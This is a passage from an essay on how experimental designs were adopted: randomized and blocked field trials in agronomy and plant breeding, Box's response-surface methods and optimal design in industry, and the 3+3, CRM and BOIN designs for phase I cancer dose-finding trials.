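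Randomization also made the work harder. Frank Engledow and Udny Yule, both at Cambridge, wrote in 1926 that a sower would have to keep reshuffling the seed packets or repeatedly walk over the prepared soil. They thought one wrong label could do more harm than a systematic pattern. NIAB's director, W. H. Parker, discussed randomization with Fisher in 1930 but kept the half-drill strip. He said field-scale randomized trials would require implements that did not exist, more skill from the staff and much more statistical work. These demands mattered because NIAB relied on agricultural colleges and on farmers who lent it land.

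NIAB also needed to convince farmers, who could inspect a half-drill strip, recognize it as an ordinary crop and copy it. Gosset thought they might ignore small plots because a farmer has "a healthy contempt for gardening". A more rigorous trial would have been of little use to NIAB unless it affected what farmers planted. The usual argument for factorials also did not apply, since a variety trial varies only one factor.

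NIAB began to change its methods when it had more varieties to test. In its report for 1930–1931, it announced greater use of smaller trials laid out like a checkerboard, so that it could test more each year. Berry suggests, as a hypothesis for further research, that randomized trials may eventually have been adopted partly because they used less land and seed.

### Testing Gosset's case on a real field

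Piepho, Malik and Williams (2026), in *An empirical comparison of systematic and randomized field experimental designs*, tested the two sides' claims on wheat yields published in 1911, in the paper to which Gosset had contributed his argument for side-by-side plots. The 1911 researchers had grown a single crop under uniform conditions and harvested it in 500 small plots. Piepho and colleagues pretended that rows of 20 plots had received five treatments, with four plots for each. Since no treatments had really been applied, any difference in yield between them was error.

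| Layout of the five treatments | Actual error variance | Variance estimated from the trial | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely random | 0.103 | 0.103 | 5.2% |
| Randomized complete blocks | 0.083 | 0.083 | 5.0% |
| Same order in every block | 0.065 | 0.089 | 1.7% |
| Order reversed in alternate blocks | 0.095 | 0.079 | 10.0% |

Both randomized layouts gave an accurate estimate of their own error, as Fisher said they would. Repeating the same order in every block reduced the actual variance by about a fifth compared with randomized blocks, which supports Gosset's claim that a systematic layout can be more precise. But the standard analysis overestimated this layout's error, so an experimenter would have missed some real differences. The layout that reversed the order in alternate blocks, which was most like the half-drill strip, was less precise than randomized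 blocks and gave twice as many false positives as it should have.

The last result is weaker evidence against the half-drill strip than it looks, because every new variety in the strip grows next to the control. The false-positive rate averaged about 5% for pairs of treatments that always lay side by side, and was 16% for the pair at opposite ends of each block, so NIAB was mostly making comparisons with the lower rate. These rates are rough because they come from 120 overlapping stretches of one field. Three other fields gave broadly similar results on the main question, and Piepho and colleagues recommend always randomizing. They also quote the statistician Terry Speed, who saw "little doubt" that Gosset was right to think the extra precision outweighed the theoretical objection.

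Some experimenters still favor unrandomized layouts, as Gosset did. Piepho and colleagues describe such layouts as quite common in trials on working farms, where people defend them because a simple repeating order makes it less likely that someone will treat the wrong plot. But Cao, Grose and colleagues wrote in *Optimal design for on-farm strip trials* (2022) that randomized designs predominate even in large on-farm trials. Neither claim is based on a count of trials, so it is unclear which layout is more common.

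The best choice also depends on what the farmer wants to know. A precision farmer may want a map of the best amount of fertilizer for each part of a field, rather than a single average. In simulations for a later version of *Optimal design for on-farm strip trials*, systematic strips produced more accurate maps when yield rose and then fell as the input increased. When yield changed linearly with the input, the two layouts did about equally well.

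### The complete block becomes the default

In research journals, the randomized complete block design became almost universal. A review of volumes 93 to 95 of the *Agronomy Journal* (2001–2003) found that 96.7% of field experiments used it. *Increasing Precision in Agronomic Field Trials Using Latin Square Designs* (Jones, Woodward and Stoller, 2014) still called it the most prevalent design, despite its inefficiencies. *Do Spatial Designs Outperform Classic Experimental Designs?* (Hoefler, González-Barrios and colleagues, 2020) also called it the most common, but cited the earlier review and a 2015 guide rather than a new count.

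The 96.7% figure refers to how researchers arranged their plots, not which treatments they compared. A factorial trial can also use complete blocks, so we cannot infer from the figure how many agronomists varied several factors together.

Statisticians have offered more elaborate layouts since the 1930s. In an incomplete-block design, which Yates introduced in 1936, each block holds only some of the treatments, so the blocks can be smaller and more uniform. The experimenter spreads the treatments so that any two can still be compared, either within a block or through other treatments. A row–column design controls for differences across the field in two directions. In a spatial design, the experimenter places treatments according to an assumed pattern of similarity between neighboring plots.

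How much agronomists lose by ignoring these layouts depends on the field. In *Performance of Randomized Block Designs in Field Experiments*, Lin, Binns and colleagues (1993) examined 60 soybean fields that had received uniform treatment. Differences in the more variable direction accounted for 39.3% of the soil variation, and differences in both directions accounted for 52.7%. Removing all the variation in both directions would therefore leave 47.3%, about 22% less than the 60.7% left after removing it in one. The real gain would be smaller, because the experimenter has to use some of the data to estimate the row and column differences.

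Hoefler and colleagues found that more structured designs gained almost nothing over a random layout in small trials. They simulated trials of 50 wheat varieties with two plots each, using real data on the varieties and the soil, and measured accuracy by the correlation between the estimated and true genetic values. When yields were noisy and varieties performed similarly across locations, an incomplete-block design called an alpha-lattice reached 0.679, compared with 0.676 for a completely random layout. The row–column and spatial designs did slightly worse than the random layout. The study did not include complete blocks, but they would probably not have done much worse than the alpha-lattice, since even the random layout nearly matched it.

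The soil in these small simulated fields may have been too uniform for any blocking to help. The alpha-lattice had a clearer advantage in trials of 200 varieties. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, on fields up to 20 times as large, found that the alpha-lattice controlled soil variation better than complete blocks did.

Many agronomists lose little by staying with complete blocks. Comparing five fertilizer treatments takes only five plots per block, and five neighboring plots are often fairly uniform. *Vignette for 'blocksdesign' package* recommends complete blocks for small and medium-sized experiments, even though the software it describes generates much more complicated designs. In the foreword to Pearce's handbook on experiments with perennial crops, the writer similarly concludes from 25 years of fruit experiments that simple designs are generally better in the long run,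 though some circumstances require complex ones.

### Why plant breeders went further

Breeders often have hundreds of candidate varieties, or lines. With 200 lines and plots of 4 by 6 meters, a single complete block covers 4,800 square meters, more than an acre. Soil can vary a great deal over that area, so a complete block loses much of its purpose.

Breeding programs have responded by routinely using the more complex designs. The wheat data that Hoefler and colleagues used came from Uruguay's national breeding program, which tested 1,314 lines between 2010 and 2017 and used alpha-lattice designs in all 60 combinations of place and year. Tadese and Piepho report in *Spatial model selection and design evaluation in the Ethiopian sorghum breeding program* that Ethiopia's sorghum breeders use row–column designs, some of which replicate every line and others only some of the lines.

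A partially replicated design gives up some accuracy to test more lines. With 100 plots, a breeder can grow 50 lines twice, or 83 lines of which about a fifth appear twice. In one of the simulations by Hoefler and colleagues, where genetic differences accounted for most of the variation in yield, accuracy was 0.921 with full replication in an alpha-lattice and 0.881 with partial replication. But choosing the best 8 of 83 lines is a stricter selection than choosing the best 8 of 50. The breeder's expected gain is

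gain = selection intensity × accuracy × genetic standard deviation,

where selection intensity measures how far the chosen lines stand above the average, in standard deviations. For normally distributed values it is about 1.52 for the best 8 of 50 and 1.77 for the best 8 of 83. The expected gain is therefore about 1.40 genetic standard deviations with full replication and 1.56 with partial replication, an improvement of more than a tenth from the same number of plots.

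Partial replication did better than full replication in most of the simulated settings. Full replication did better when yields were noisy and the breeder had no genetic markers. Markers let breeders use information about one line to improve the estimates for its relatives.

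## How response-surface designs spread in chemical engineering while optimal designs stalled

An agronomist waits a season for results, so she has to plan the whole experiment before sowing. An industrial chemist often has results within a day and can use them to choose the next experiment. The agricultural methods developed at Rothamsted therefore suited the chemical industry badly at first. They spread in the industry after George Box and his colleagues redesigned them to use quick results.

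### Box at ICI

Box came to statistics through chemistry. During the Second World War, the British army moved him to a research station working on defense against chemical weapons. Animal experiments there gave extremely variable results and the station had no statistician, so he taught himself statistics, mostly from the work of Fisher and his followers. He worked at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) from 1948 to 1956 (DeGroot, 1987, *A Conversation with George Box*).

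Box recalls that when he suggested designed experiments to ICI's chemists and engineers, they replied, "Oh, we've tried that and it didn't work." They had tried a single huge factorial design covering every factor they thought important, each at several settings. Five factors at four settings each would need 1,024 runs. After a few runs they would realize that they should be using much higher temperatures or had left out something important, and they would abandon the plan. Box thought the mistake was planning the whole investigation at the start, when the experimenters knew least about the process.

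Box and two chemists, K. B. Wilson and P. V. Youle, decided to watch how process-improvement teams worked before trying to help them, according to Box (2000), *Statistics for Discovery*. He concluded that the teams' chemists feared statistics would stop them from acting on each result as it arrived, and that they were right to refuse it. Box was describing his own work about fifty years later, but his account explains why his methods took the form they did. He and Wilson presented them to the Royal Statistical Society in a paper published in 1951.

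### One cycle, step by step

Suppose a chemist runs a reaction at 80 °C for 60 minutes and gets a yield of about 58%. She starts with a small factorial around these conditions:

| | 50 minutes | 70 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 75 °C | 46% | 54% |
| 85 °C | 61% | 67% |

Three more runs at the center average 58%, close to the corners' average of 57%. The extra heat also adds about as much at one time as at the other. A sloping plane therefore fits well enough. If *x*₁ is the temperature in steps of 5 °C from 80 °C, and *x*₂ is the time in steps of 10 minutes from 60 minutes, the plane is

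yield = 57.4 + 7*x*₁ + 3.5*x*₂.

In the next stage, called steepest ascent, she moves uphill by changing the conditions in proportion to their slopes. She takes half a step of time for each step of temperature, so she adds 5 minutes for every 5 °C.

| Conditions | Yield predicted by the plane | Actual yield |
|---|---|---|
| 90 °C, 70 minutes | 75% | 71% |
| 100 °C, 80 minutes | 92% | 76% |
| 110 °C, 90 minutes | 110% | 72% |

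The plane soon predicts an impossible yield, but the direction it gives is useful. That direction depends partly on her judgment about step sizes. If she had counted time in steps of 20 minutes, the two slopes would have been equal, and she would have added 20 minutes for every 5 °C.

She now runs a second factorial around 100 °C and 80 minutes, with wider steps of 10 °C and 20 minutes:

| | 60 minutes | 100 minutes |
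|---|---|---|
| 90 °C | 69% | 75% |
| 110 °C | 73% | 71% |

Three runs at the new center average 76%, while the corners average 72%. The four-point gap shows that the surface is curved, but she can't tell from it how much of the curvature comes from temperature and how much from time. To separate them, she adds four runs that change one condition at a time: 86 and 114 °C at 80 minutes, and 52 and 108 minutes at 100 °C. The two temperature runs average 70% and the two time runs average 74%, so most of the curvature comes from temperature.

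The corners, the center runs and these outer "star" runs make up a central composite design. Draper and Pukelsheim (1996), in *An overview of design of experiments*, point out that the star amounts to a set of one-factor-at-a-time experiments. The chemist keeps the factorial she has already run and adds the star only if she needs it. With five factors, a factorial at three settings each takes 243 runs, while a central composite design can take 26 plus a few at the center.

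With *z*₁ and *z*₂ for temperature and time in the new steps, the fitted surface is

yield = 76 + *z*₂ − 3*z*₁² − *z*₂² − 2*z*₁*z*₂.

Setting both slopes to zero gives *z*₁ = −0.25 and *z*₂ = 0.75, or 97.5 °C and 95 minutes, with a predicted yield of 76.4%. She could make a few runs there to check. But the center, at 100 °C and 80 minutes, gives almost the same yield in less time, so she may prefer to stay there. Real surfaces often have different settings with nearly the same yield. Draper and Pukelsheim cite a study by Box and Youle in which a plane of combinations of time, concentration and temperature gave the maximum yield.

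She has used 21 runs to raise the yield from 58% to 76%, and could have stopped after any stage. Box made the same point with paper helicopters. One fractional factorial followed by steepest ascent raised their flight time from 2.23 to 3.47 seconds in 21 runs. A manufacturer might stop there until competitors began to catch up.

### How far the methods spread

Box also taught the methods outside ICI. In his memoir, *An Accidental Statistician*, he recalls teaching experimental design at Salford Technical College two nights a week after work. According to DeGroot, he joined the University of Wisconsin in 1960 and was the first chair of its statistics department.

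In the mid-1960s response-surface methods were still used mostly in the chemical and process industries, but they later spread further. Myers, Montgomery and colleagues, reviewing work since 1989, described "widespread application" over the preceding 15 years, and Draper and Pukelsheim judged that central composite designs had stood the test of time. These specialists were giving their opinions and did not count how many suitable experiments used the designs.

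Box was less satisfied, and in *Statistics for Discovery* he asked why investigators in engineering and the physical sciences rarely used statistics at all. He blamed introductory courses that taught probability and hypothesis testing, which engineers found of little use. He also cited an estimate that about 3,000 of the roughly 4,000 American Statistical Association members in industry worked in pharmaceuticals, which left few to help other industries.

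One of Box's examples shows how late factorials could reach a large manufacturer. Engineers at SKF, the world's largest maker of bearings, planned to test whether a different casing would shorten a bearing's life, with about four runs for each casing. Christer Hellstrand, who had studied at Wisconsin, suggested also varying the heat treatment and the osculation (how closely the balls fit against the casing) in the same runs. None of the three factors made a significant difference on its own, but changing heat treatment and osculation together increased bearing life fivefold. Box thought SKF had missed this for decades because its engineers had changed one factor at a time. He was guessing about the company's earlier experiments, but engineers who worked that way would have missed the effect.

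Response-surface methods thus became standard among people who designed experiments for industrial processes. Many engineers were never part of that group.

### Experimenting on the production line

A factory manager can't make large changes to a full-scale process without risking unsaleable product. In *Evolutionary Operation*, Box (1957) proposed running the process so that it always yields information as well as product. Operators make changes too small to spoil the output and repeat them until they can distinguish the effects from random variation.

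With two variables, the operators rotate through the standard conditions and the four corners of a small factorial around them. After *n* full cycles, each effect has a standard error of σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of a single batch. If σ is 1 percentage point of yield and a change adds half a point, the standard error falls to half the effect after 16 cycles, or 80 batches. Halving the size of the change usually halves its effect, so the operators then need four times as many batches. This is practical because they would have made the batches anyway.

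In *Evolutionary operations*, Bender, Douglass and Kramer describe how to run the method with existing staff. They recommend studying only one or two variables and posting the results on a board where interested employees can follow them. In the first cycle, the staff have no data on random variation, so they use an estimate from earlier work.

There is less evidence about how many factories used Evolutionary Operation, or when they stopped. Several people proposed variants to correct its real or supposed faults. By 1974 the only variant known to have been used much was Simplex Evolutionary Operation. For two variables, it tests three conditions, drops the worst and replaces it with its mirror image across the line joining the other two. The basic method requires a plant to keep experimenting indefinitely for gains of a fraction of a point, which takes patience even when each batch costs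 nothing extra.

### Kiefer's separate school

Optimal design had no comparable base in industry. Kirstine Smith, who found the first optimal plans in 1918, became a schoolteacher in Denmark in 1924 because she wanted to work more closely with people, according to Atkinson. Jack Kiefer developed the modern theory as an academic mathematician. More than 45 of his publications were on optimal design, according to Amstat News' *Jack Carl Kiefer* (2020).

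Kiefer was a visiting professor at Oxford in 1958–59 and presented his theory to the Royal Statistical Society, as Box and Wilson had done with theirs. He argued that the traditional balanced designs were not always best for testing hypotheses. Wynn (1992), in *Introduction to Kiefer (1959)*, calls the meeting "a clash of statistical cultures". The remarks that Atkinson quotes are prickly but not openly hostile. The proposer of the vote of thanks said Kiefer had shown "just how useful mathematics is in the theory of design", which could be praise or sarcasm. Kiefer replied that he was disappointed by how many comments came from "a careless reading" of his paper. Atkinson notes that Box did not comment.

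The response-surface and optimal-design schools worked on similar subjects and differed more in whom they worked with. *One hundred years of the design of experiments*, by Atkinson and Bailey, groups optimality with industrial experiments and separates both from agricultural trials. Box later complained that theorists had developed many optimality criteria without ever needing to take part in designing an actual experiment.

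The statistician Jeff Wu belonged to both schools. In Chipman and Joseph (2016), *A Conversation with Jeff Wu*, he recalls persuading Kiefer to teach optimal design at Berkeley. Kiefer agreed on condition that Wu find eight students, and about half of them dropped out within weeks. Wu wrote his thesis on optimal design and moved to Wisconsin in 1977, but soon changed direction because he saw that optimal designs depended heavily on the assumed model. Box and two colleagues attacked these designs in a 1978 textbook, and Wu thought the attack was a bit unfair but had a valid point.

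Box also had a practical reason to prefer factorials. The eight runs of a three-factor factorial form the corners of a cube, and each of the twelve edges joins two runs that differ in only one factor, so an engineer can see what changed and form an idea about why. Computed designs often scatter their runs irregularly, which makes such comparisons harder. If only three of the factors in a 16-run plan for eight factors turn out to matter, the plan contains a complete factorial in those three, run twice, whichever three they are. This helps engineers who don't know in advance which factors matter. A D-optimal plan for the wrong model may give them little help in finding a better one.

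### What software changed

Before computing became cheap, few experimenters could have found an optimal design for an awkward problem. Atkinson's photographic experiment, with 20 candidate conditions and 20 runs, has about 69 billion possible plans if conditions can be repeated. An exchange algorithm avoids checking them all. It starts with any workable plan, tries replacing each run with each candidate, and keeps a swap that increases the determinant of the information matrix. One pass takes at most 400 trial swaps. The algorithm stops when no swap helps. The software usually then repeats the search from other starting plans, because the first search may have missed a better design.

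Wu says that optimal design "has come back very strongly" with commercial software such as JMP. A friend at Procter & Gamble told him that physical and engineering limits ruled out the corners of almost every region the company studied, so its experimenters almost always used optimal designs. Fairly simple algorithms made the idea practical. Wu thinks Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem contributed little to this success because it applies to proportions of runs rather than to a fixed number of them.

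Wu's evidence is a second-hand report about one company. Phil Kay, who works for JMP, is more pessimistic. He writes in *Statistical designs are the tools you need* that industry did not widely adopt these designs even though they met real needs, and he blames technical jargon and a confusing array of choices. Both accounts could be true if the designs spread mainly among experimenters with irregular problems and good software. Experimenters with a simple rectangular region had less reason to switch, since a standard design was often nearly as efficient.

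### Simpler packages

Genichi Taguchi, a Japanese engineer, offered manufacturers a clear goal and a short list of experimental plans. The goal was to make products robust against variation that the maker can't control. His ideas reached the United States around 1980, according to Amstat News' *A Collection of Articles by George Box*.

Box explains the idea with a laundry detergent that works less well when the wash is cooler than intended. Suppose its cleaning score drops 4 points for every 10 °C of cooling, and each extra percent of some ingredient reduces that drop by 2 points. Adding 2% makes the score independent of temperature. Box warns that this calculation ignores how high the score is, so the new detergent could be equally bad at every temperature.

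Taguchi's experimenters chose their plans from printed tables. His 18-run table can handle one factor at two settings and seven at three, which together have 4,374 possible combinations. When Wu, Box and others visited Japan in 1986, their hosts in Nagoya presented case studies, nearly all of which used the 18-run or 36-run table. The Japanese engineers ignored interactions in their analyses, as Taguchi advised, yet repeatedly reported success. The hosts had presumably chosen their better examples, but Wu was impressed enough to look for an explanation. He and Michael Hamada later found that experimenters could often recover important interactions from such tables by considering only models that included, for each interaction, the main effect of at least one of its factors.

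Box credited Taguchi with making industry aware of robust design but thought better solutions from 1957 and 1964 had been overlooked. He also objected to Taguchi's signal-to-noise ratios, which combine separate effects into one number and so hide which setting caused which effect. People using Taguchi's plans often analyzed several tests of one batch as if each test came from a separate batch. If an engineer mixes one batch of detergent and tests it at four temperatures, all four results share the quirks of that batch. Treating them as results from four batches can make the effect of the recipe look more certain than it is.

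The tables spread despite these faults, probably because an engineer could use them without a statistician or a computer. But most of the Swedish manufacturers surveyed in *Robust design methodology* did not use the approach.

Six Sigma, a quality program that began at Motorola in the 1980s, made experimental design part of staff training. Employees earn titles such as Green Belt and Black Belt, and learn to use designed experiments as one of many tools for improving a process. The program's best-known target, 3.4 defects per million, assumes that the average of a normally distributed measurement will drift from six standard deviations inside its limit to 4.5. Without that drift, only about one item in a billion would exceed the limit. The number of Black Belts at a company shows how many people it has trained, but is weak evidence that they still design experiments a year later.

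Definitive screening designs, a more recent package, test each factor at three settings. Most runs come in mirror-image pairs, where every factor set high in one run is set low in the other. This keeps curvature and two-factor interactions from distorting the estimated main effects. Kay used one to study five variables in a filtration process and doubled its productivity in 15 runs. A full quadratic model for five factors has 21 coefficients, so 15 runs can't estimate them all. The design therefore works best when only a few effects matter. Kay says these designs have been much more successful than earlier optimal designs because they are simpler, but he gives no figures, and his employer sells software that produces them.

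### Bayesian optimization in the laboratory

Bayesian optimization gives chemists the quick feedback that Box's colleagues wanted. After each result, software updates a model that predicts the yield at every untried condition and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The software then recommends the condition that looks most useful to try next.

Suppose the best yield so far is 69%. The model predicts a yield of 70% at one condition, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 65% at another, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A common rule chooses the condition with the larger expected improvement over 69%, counting any lower result as zero. The expected improvement is 1.4 points for the first condition and 2.3 for the second, so the software recommends the second, even though its predicted yield is lower.

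Kay thinks Bayesian optimization might help bring formal design closer to the way scientists naturally work. He describes a study in which 69 scientists at a summer school on experimental design tried to maximize the yield of a simulated DNA-copying reaction with 12 variables. Most held some variables fixed, searched around conditions that had given good results, and tried more distant conditions when the gains declined. With Bayesian optimization, scientists could still work one experiment at a time and reject the software's suggestions.

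This is a software company's hope for the method and does not show how many chemists use it. The method also solves only part of the problem that Box met at ICI. He distinguished merely sequential procedures, which update their conclusions within a fixed model, from iterative ones, in which the investigator can change the model. Bayesian optimization usually searches within factors and ranges that the chemist chose beforehand. If she left out the catalyst that matters, she has to notice this herself and start again with new factors.

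Automation may also reduce the value of choosing each run carefully. Kay expects methods designed for small numbers of runs to lose their purpose when a laboratory can carry out dozens or hundreds at once. A chemist with such equipment gets many results together, as an agronomist does at harvest, but doesn't have to wait for the next growing season to start another batch.

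## Which designs drug developers used before and after regulators asked

Since 1990, cancer researchers have had a method much like Bayesian optimization for phase I trials, the earliest tests of a new treatment in people. In these trials, investigators often test several doses of a drug on a total of about twenty patients to find one for later trials. A badly chosen dose does more harm than a badly chosen condition in a chemistry laboratory, because a patient who gets too little probably gains nothing and one who gets too much may be seriously harmed. Results usually arrive within weeks, so investigators can use them to choose the next dose. An efficient adaptive design should therefore appeal to them more than to almost anyone.

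Investigators traditionally look for the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose that does not cause too many dose-limiting toxicities. These are severe side effects, which investigators usually define before the trial as grade 3 or higher on a standard scale where grade 5 is death.

### The 3+3 rule

Most investigators find this dose with a simple rule called 3+3, described in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024). Three patients get the lowest dose. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients get the next dose up. If one of them does, three more patients get the same dose, and the investigators move up only if none of these three has one. If two or more patients at a dose have a dose-limiting toxicity, that dose is too high. The investigators then return to the dose below, add patients until six have received it, and recommend it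 if no more than one of the six has had a dose-limiting toxicity.

A doctor can memorize this rule and apply it without a statistician. But it makes poor use of the data, because the decision at each dose ignores the results from all other doses. O'Quigley and Zohar (2006), in *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies*, call such a design "memoryless".

The rule is also more cautious than it looks. If a dose causes toxicity in a proportion *p* of patients, the probability that the investigators move past it is

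(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)⁵.

The first term is the chance of no toxicities in three patients, and the second is the chance of one in the first three and none in the next three. Suppose four doses have true toxicity rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and the investigators would accept a 30% rate. Their chances of passing these doses are 97%, 91%, 71% and 49%, so only 31% of trials get past all four. In the rest, the investigators end up with a lower dose or none.

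### The continual reassessment method

John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Lloyd Fisher published the continual reassessment method (CRM) in 1990. It uses every patient's result to estimate the toxicity rate at every dose. Before the trial begins, the investigators choose a target toxicity rate, often 25% or 30%, and guess the rate at each dose. A statistical model with one or two unknown numbers then adjusts those guesses to fit the results.

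In one common version, the estimated rate at each dose is the guess raised to a power *a*, which starts at 1. Suppose the guesses for four doses are 5%, 12%, 25% and 40%, and the target is 25%. At first, the third dose matches the target. If several patients then have toxicities and *a* falls to 0.7, the four estimates become 12%, 23%, 38% and 53%, so the next patients get the second dose. The investigators repeat the calculation after each patient or small group, usually without skipping a dose when they increase it.

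O'Quigley and Zohar show the effect in a retrospective analysis of a trial of the cancer drug lurtotecan. A third of the patients who received 3.7 mg/m² had a dose-limiting toxicity, as did half or more of those who received the two higher doses. On average, the CRM would have given 3.7 mg/m² to 49% of patients, compared with 30% in the actual trial, and the two higher doses to 23% instead of 40%. O'Quigley helped invent the method, so he was not a neutral judge, but other statisticians' simulations mostly support the same conclusion.

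Like the toxicologist's optimal doses, the method relies on a guess about the curve that the trial is meant to estimate. Someone also has to refit the model whenever results come in, and Li and colleagues note that many practitioners see its decisions as coming from a black box.

### BOIN's printed table

The Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) moves the statistical work to before the trial. Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions*, give the calculation. The investigators choose a target rate φ, a lower rate φ₁ at which the dose would be too weak, and a higher rate φ₂ at which it would be too toxic. The recommended defaults are φ₁ = 0.6φ and φ₂ = 1.4φ, so a 30% target comes with 18% and 42%. The boundary for moving up is

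λₑ = log[(1 − φ₁)/(1 − φ)] / log[φ(1 − φ₁)/(φ₁(1 − φ))],

which is 0.236 for these values. A matching formula with φ₂ gives the boundary for moving down, 0.359. If 23.6% of patients at a dose have had a toxicity, a true rate of 18% explains the results exactly as well as a true rate of 30% does. Below that boundary, 18% is the better explanation and the investigators move up.

Neither boundary depends on the number of patients, so a statistician can turn them into a table and print it before anyone enrolls:

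| Patients treated at this dose | Move up if toxicities number | Stay if they number | Move down if they number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 or more |
| 6 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
| 9 | 0 to 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
| 12 | 0 to 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or more |

If one patient in a group of three has a dose-limiting toxicity, investigators using 3+3 give three more patients the same dose. Investigators using BOIN do the same, because the observed rate of 33% lies between the boundaries. If none of the new patients has a toxicity, the total is one in six, and under both designs the next group gets a higher dose.

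The designs lead to different decisions if one of the new patients has a toxicity. Under 3+3, two toxicities in six patients is too many, so the investigators lower the dose. Under BOIN, 33% is still close to the 30% target, so three more patients get the same dose. If none of those three has a toxicity, the total is two in nine, or 22%, and the investigators move up from a dose that they would have rejected under 3+3.

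Under BOIN's separate safety rule, investigators permanently drop a dose and all higher doses once the probability that its true toxicity rate exceeds the target passes 95%. With a 30% target, this happens after three toxicities in three patients or four in six. At the end of the trial, they smooth the observed rates so that they never fall as the dose rises, and recommend the dose whose smoothed rate is closest to the target. For example, if two of six patients have toxicities at one dose and one of six at the next dose up, smoothing gives both doses a rate of three in twelve.

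Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that BOIN mainly uses data from the current dose, so it lacks some of what attracted statisticians to the CRM. They report that it still performs about as well as the CRM and better than 3+3. Statisticians call it "model-assisted" rather than "model-based" because nobody has to fit a model during the trial.

### Three decades of published trials

Someone who read only the methodological journals would conclude that 3+3 had died out long ago. Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, found 722 papers on dose-finding methods published since 1990. Model-based methods accounted for more than 60% of the new designs, and fixed rules for less than 10%. Published trials show nearly the opposite:

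| Years | Trials with model-based or model-assisted designs |
|---|---|
| 1991–2006 | 1.6% |
| 2008–2014 | 5.4% |
| 2014–2019 | about 8% |
| 2020–2022 | about 10% |

The last figure comes from Li and colleagues, who quote the others from earlier reviews. They found 218 trials that raised doses step by step, of which 161 (74%) used 3+3. Another 14 used the CRM, seven used BOIN, and three used mTPI, a table-based design similar to BOIN, for a total of 24 (11%). With so few trials, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 15%, so the apparent rise from 8% may be due to chance.

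An earlier rise is easier to believe. *Dose-finding designs for trials of molecularly targeted agents and immunotherapies* (Chiuzan, Shtaynberger and colleagues, 2017), the source of the 5.4% figure from 1,712 trials, also gives results by year. Model-based and other novel designs rose from 2.3% of trials in 2009 to 9.7% in 2014. Their share therefore seems to have grown quickly from a low level and then changed little for several years.

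Li and colleagues also say that the share of trials using 3+3 fell from 88% to 74%. But the 88% comes from a review of drug-combination trials, while fewer than half of the trials in their newer sample combined drugs. They left out 72 papers that they could not access, and they could not identify the method used in 17 of the 218 trials.

Investigators who gave up 3+3 often chose another simple rule. *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs* covers 84 phase I trials of targeted drugs, of which 49% used 3+3, 42% used accelerated titration and only 7% used a modified CRM. In accelerated titration, investigators typically treat one patient at each dose until side effects appear, then switch to larger groups. This speeds up the climb through doses too low to help anyone, which is the most obvious fault of 3+3, and it doesn't require a model.

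Investigators have used model-based designs more often where the standard 3+3 rule fits badly. Some treatments, such as radiotherapy, can cause harm long after the first few weeks, so under 3+3 new patients would face long waits for each group's results. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* identified 141 trials with designs made for this problem. Of these, 41% used a version of the CRM that gives partial weight to patients with incomplete follow-up, and 54% used the simpler rolling six, a variant of 3+3 that lets up to six patients start before the first results are complete. These percentages cover only trials that used a special design, and other investigators with the same problem may have kept 3+3.

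### What the old rule does to the dose

Simulations have not persuaded many clinical investigators that the newer designs are worth the trouble. Silva, Yap and colleagues therefore studied real trials in *Would the Recommended Dose Have Been Different Using Novel Dose-Finding Designs?* (2021). They randomly sampled 60 of the rule-based trials that Chiuzan and colleagues had collected. Of these, 22 had followed the 3+3 design, tested at least three doses, found a maximum tolerated dose and published enough data to re-analyze.

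With a target toxicity rate of 25%, the CRM picked the same dose as the original investigators in 12 of the 22 trials, the next dose up in nine, and the next dose down in one. BOIN picked the investigators' dose in 14 trials and the next dose up in eight. In the eight trials where both methods picked a higher dose, between 18% and 40% of the patients at that dose had a toxicity. At the doses the original investigators recommended, the rate was never above 17% and was usually zero.

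In a trial of the lymphoma drug brentuximab vedotin, for example, the investigators recommended a dose at which one of twelve patients had a toxicity. At the next dose up, three of twelve did, which is exactly the 25% target. In a trial of the drug E7820, the investigators recommended a dose with no toxicities in four patients over a higher dose with two in six. Both new methods chose the higher dose in each trial. Two toxicities in six patients is weak evidence, though, because the true rate could plausibly be as low as 4% or as high as 78%.

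Silva and colleagues also replayed each trial from the start, letting the new designs choose every dose. The results were similar, but when the original trial had not treated enough patients at a dose, they had to simulate the rest. They simulated about half the patients under the CRM and a quarter under BOIN. The comparison shows that the choice of design often changes the dose, and that 3+3 leads investigators to aim for a toxicity rate below 25%. Because no one knows the true toxicity rates in these trials, it cannot show that patients would have been better off with the higher dose.

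The CRM and 3+3 sometimes lead to the same dose. In *Continual reassessment method for dose escalation clinical trials in oncology*, James, Symeonides and colleagues (2016) re-ran an AstraZeneca trial under 3+3 and under the CRM with six different starting guesses, and every version led to the same dose.

The advantage also shrinks when there are few doses. Hinsley (2019), in *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design*, simulated 10,000 trials with three doses under each of six sets of true toxicity rates. On average, 3+3 led to the correct dose 46% of the time. The CRM did so 36% to 49% of the time, depending on the starting guess and the number of patients in each group, and a poor guess made it clearly worse than 3+3. Silva and colleagues agree that 3+3 can be about as efficient when there are only three doses.

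Of the 218 trials that Li and colleagues studied, 109 had only two or three dose levels, so perhaps half of the investigators who ignored the better design lost little by it. Investigators who tested more dose levels had less reason to ignore it, but the counts suggest that few of them switched either. Among the trials with more than five dose levels, 39 used 3+3 and only six used the CRM.

### What Project Optimus asked for

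In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched Project Optimus, an effort to change how companies choose doses of cancer drugs. The agency was more concerned with whether the maximum tolerated dose was the right dose to look for than with how precisely investigators found it.

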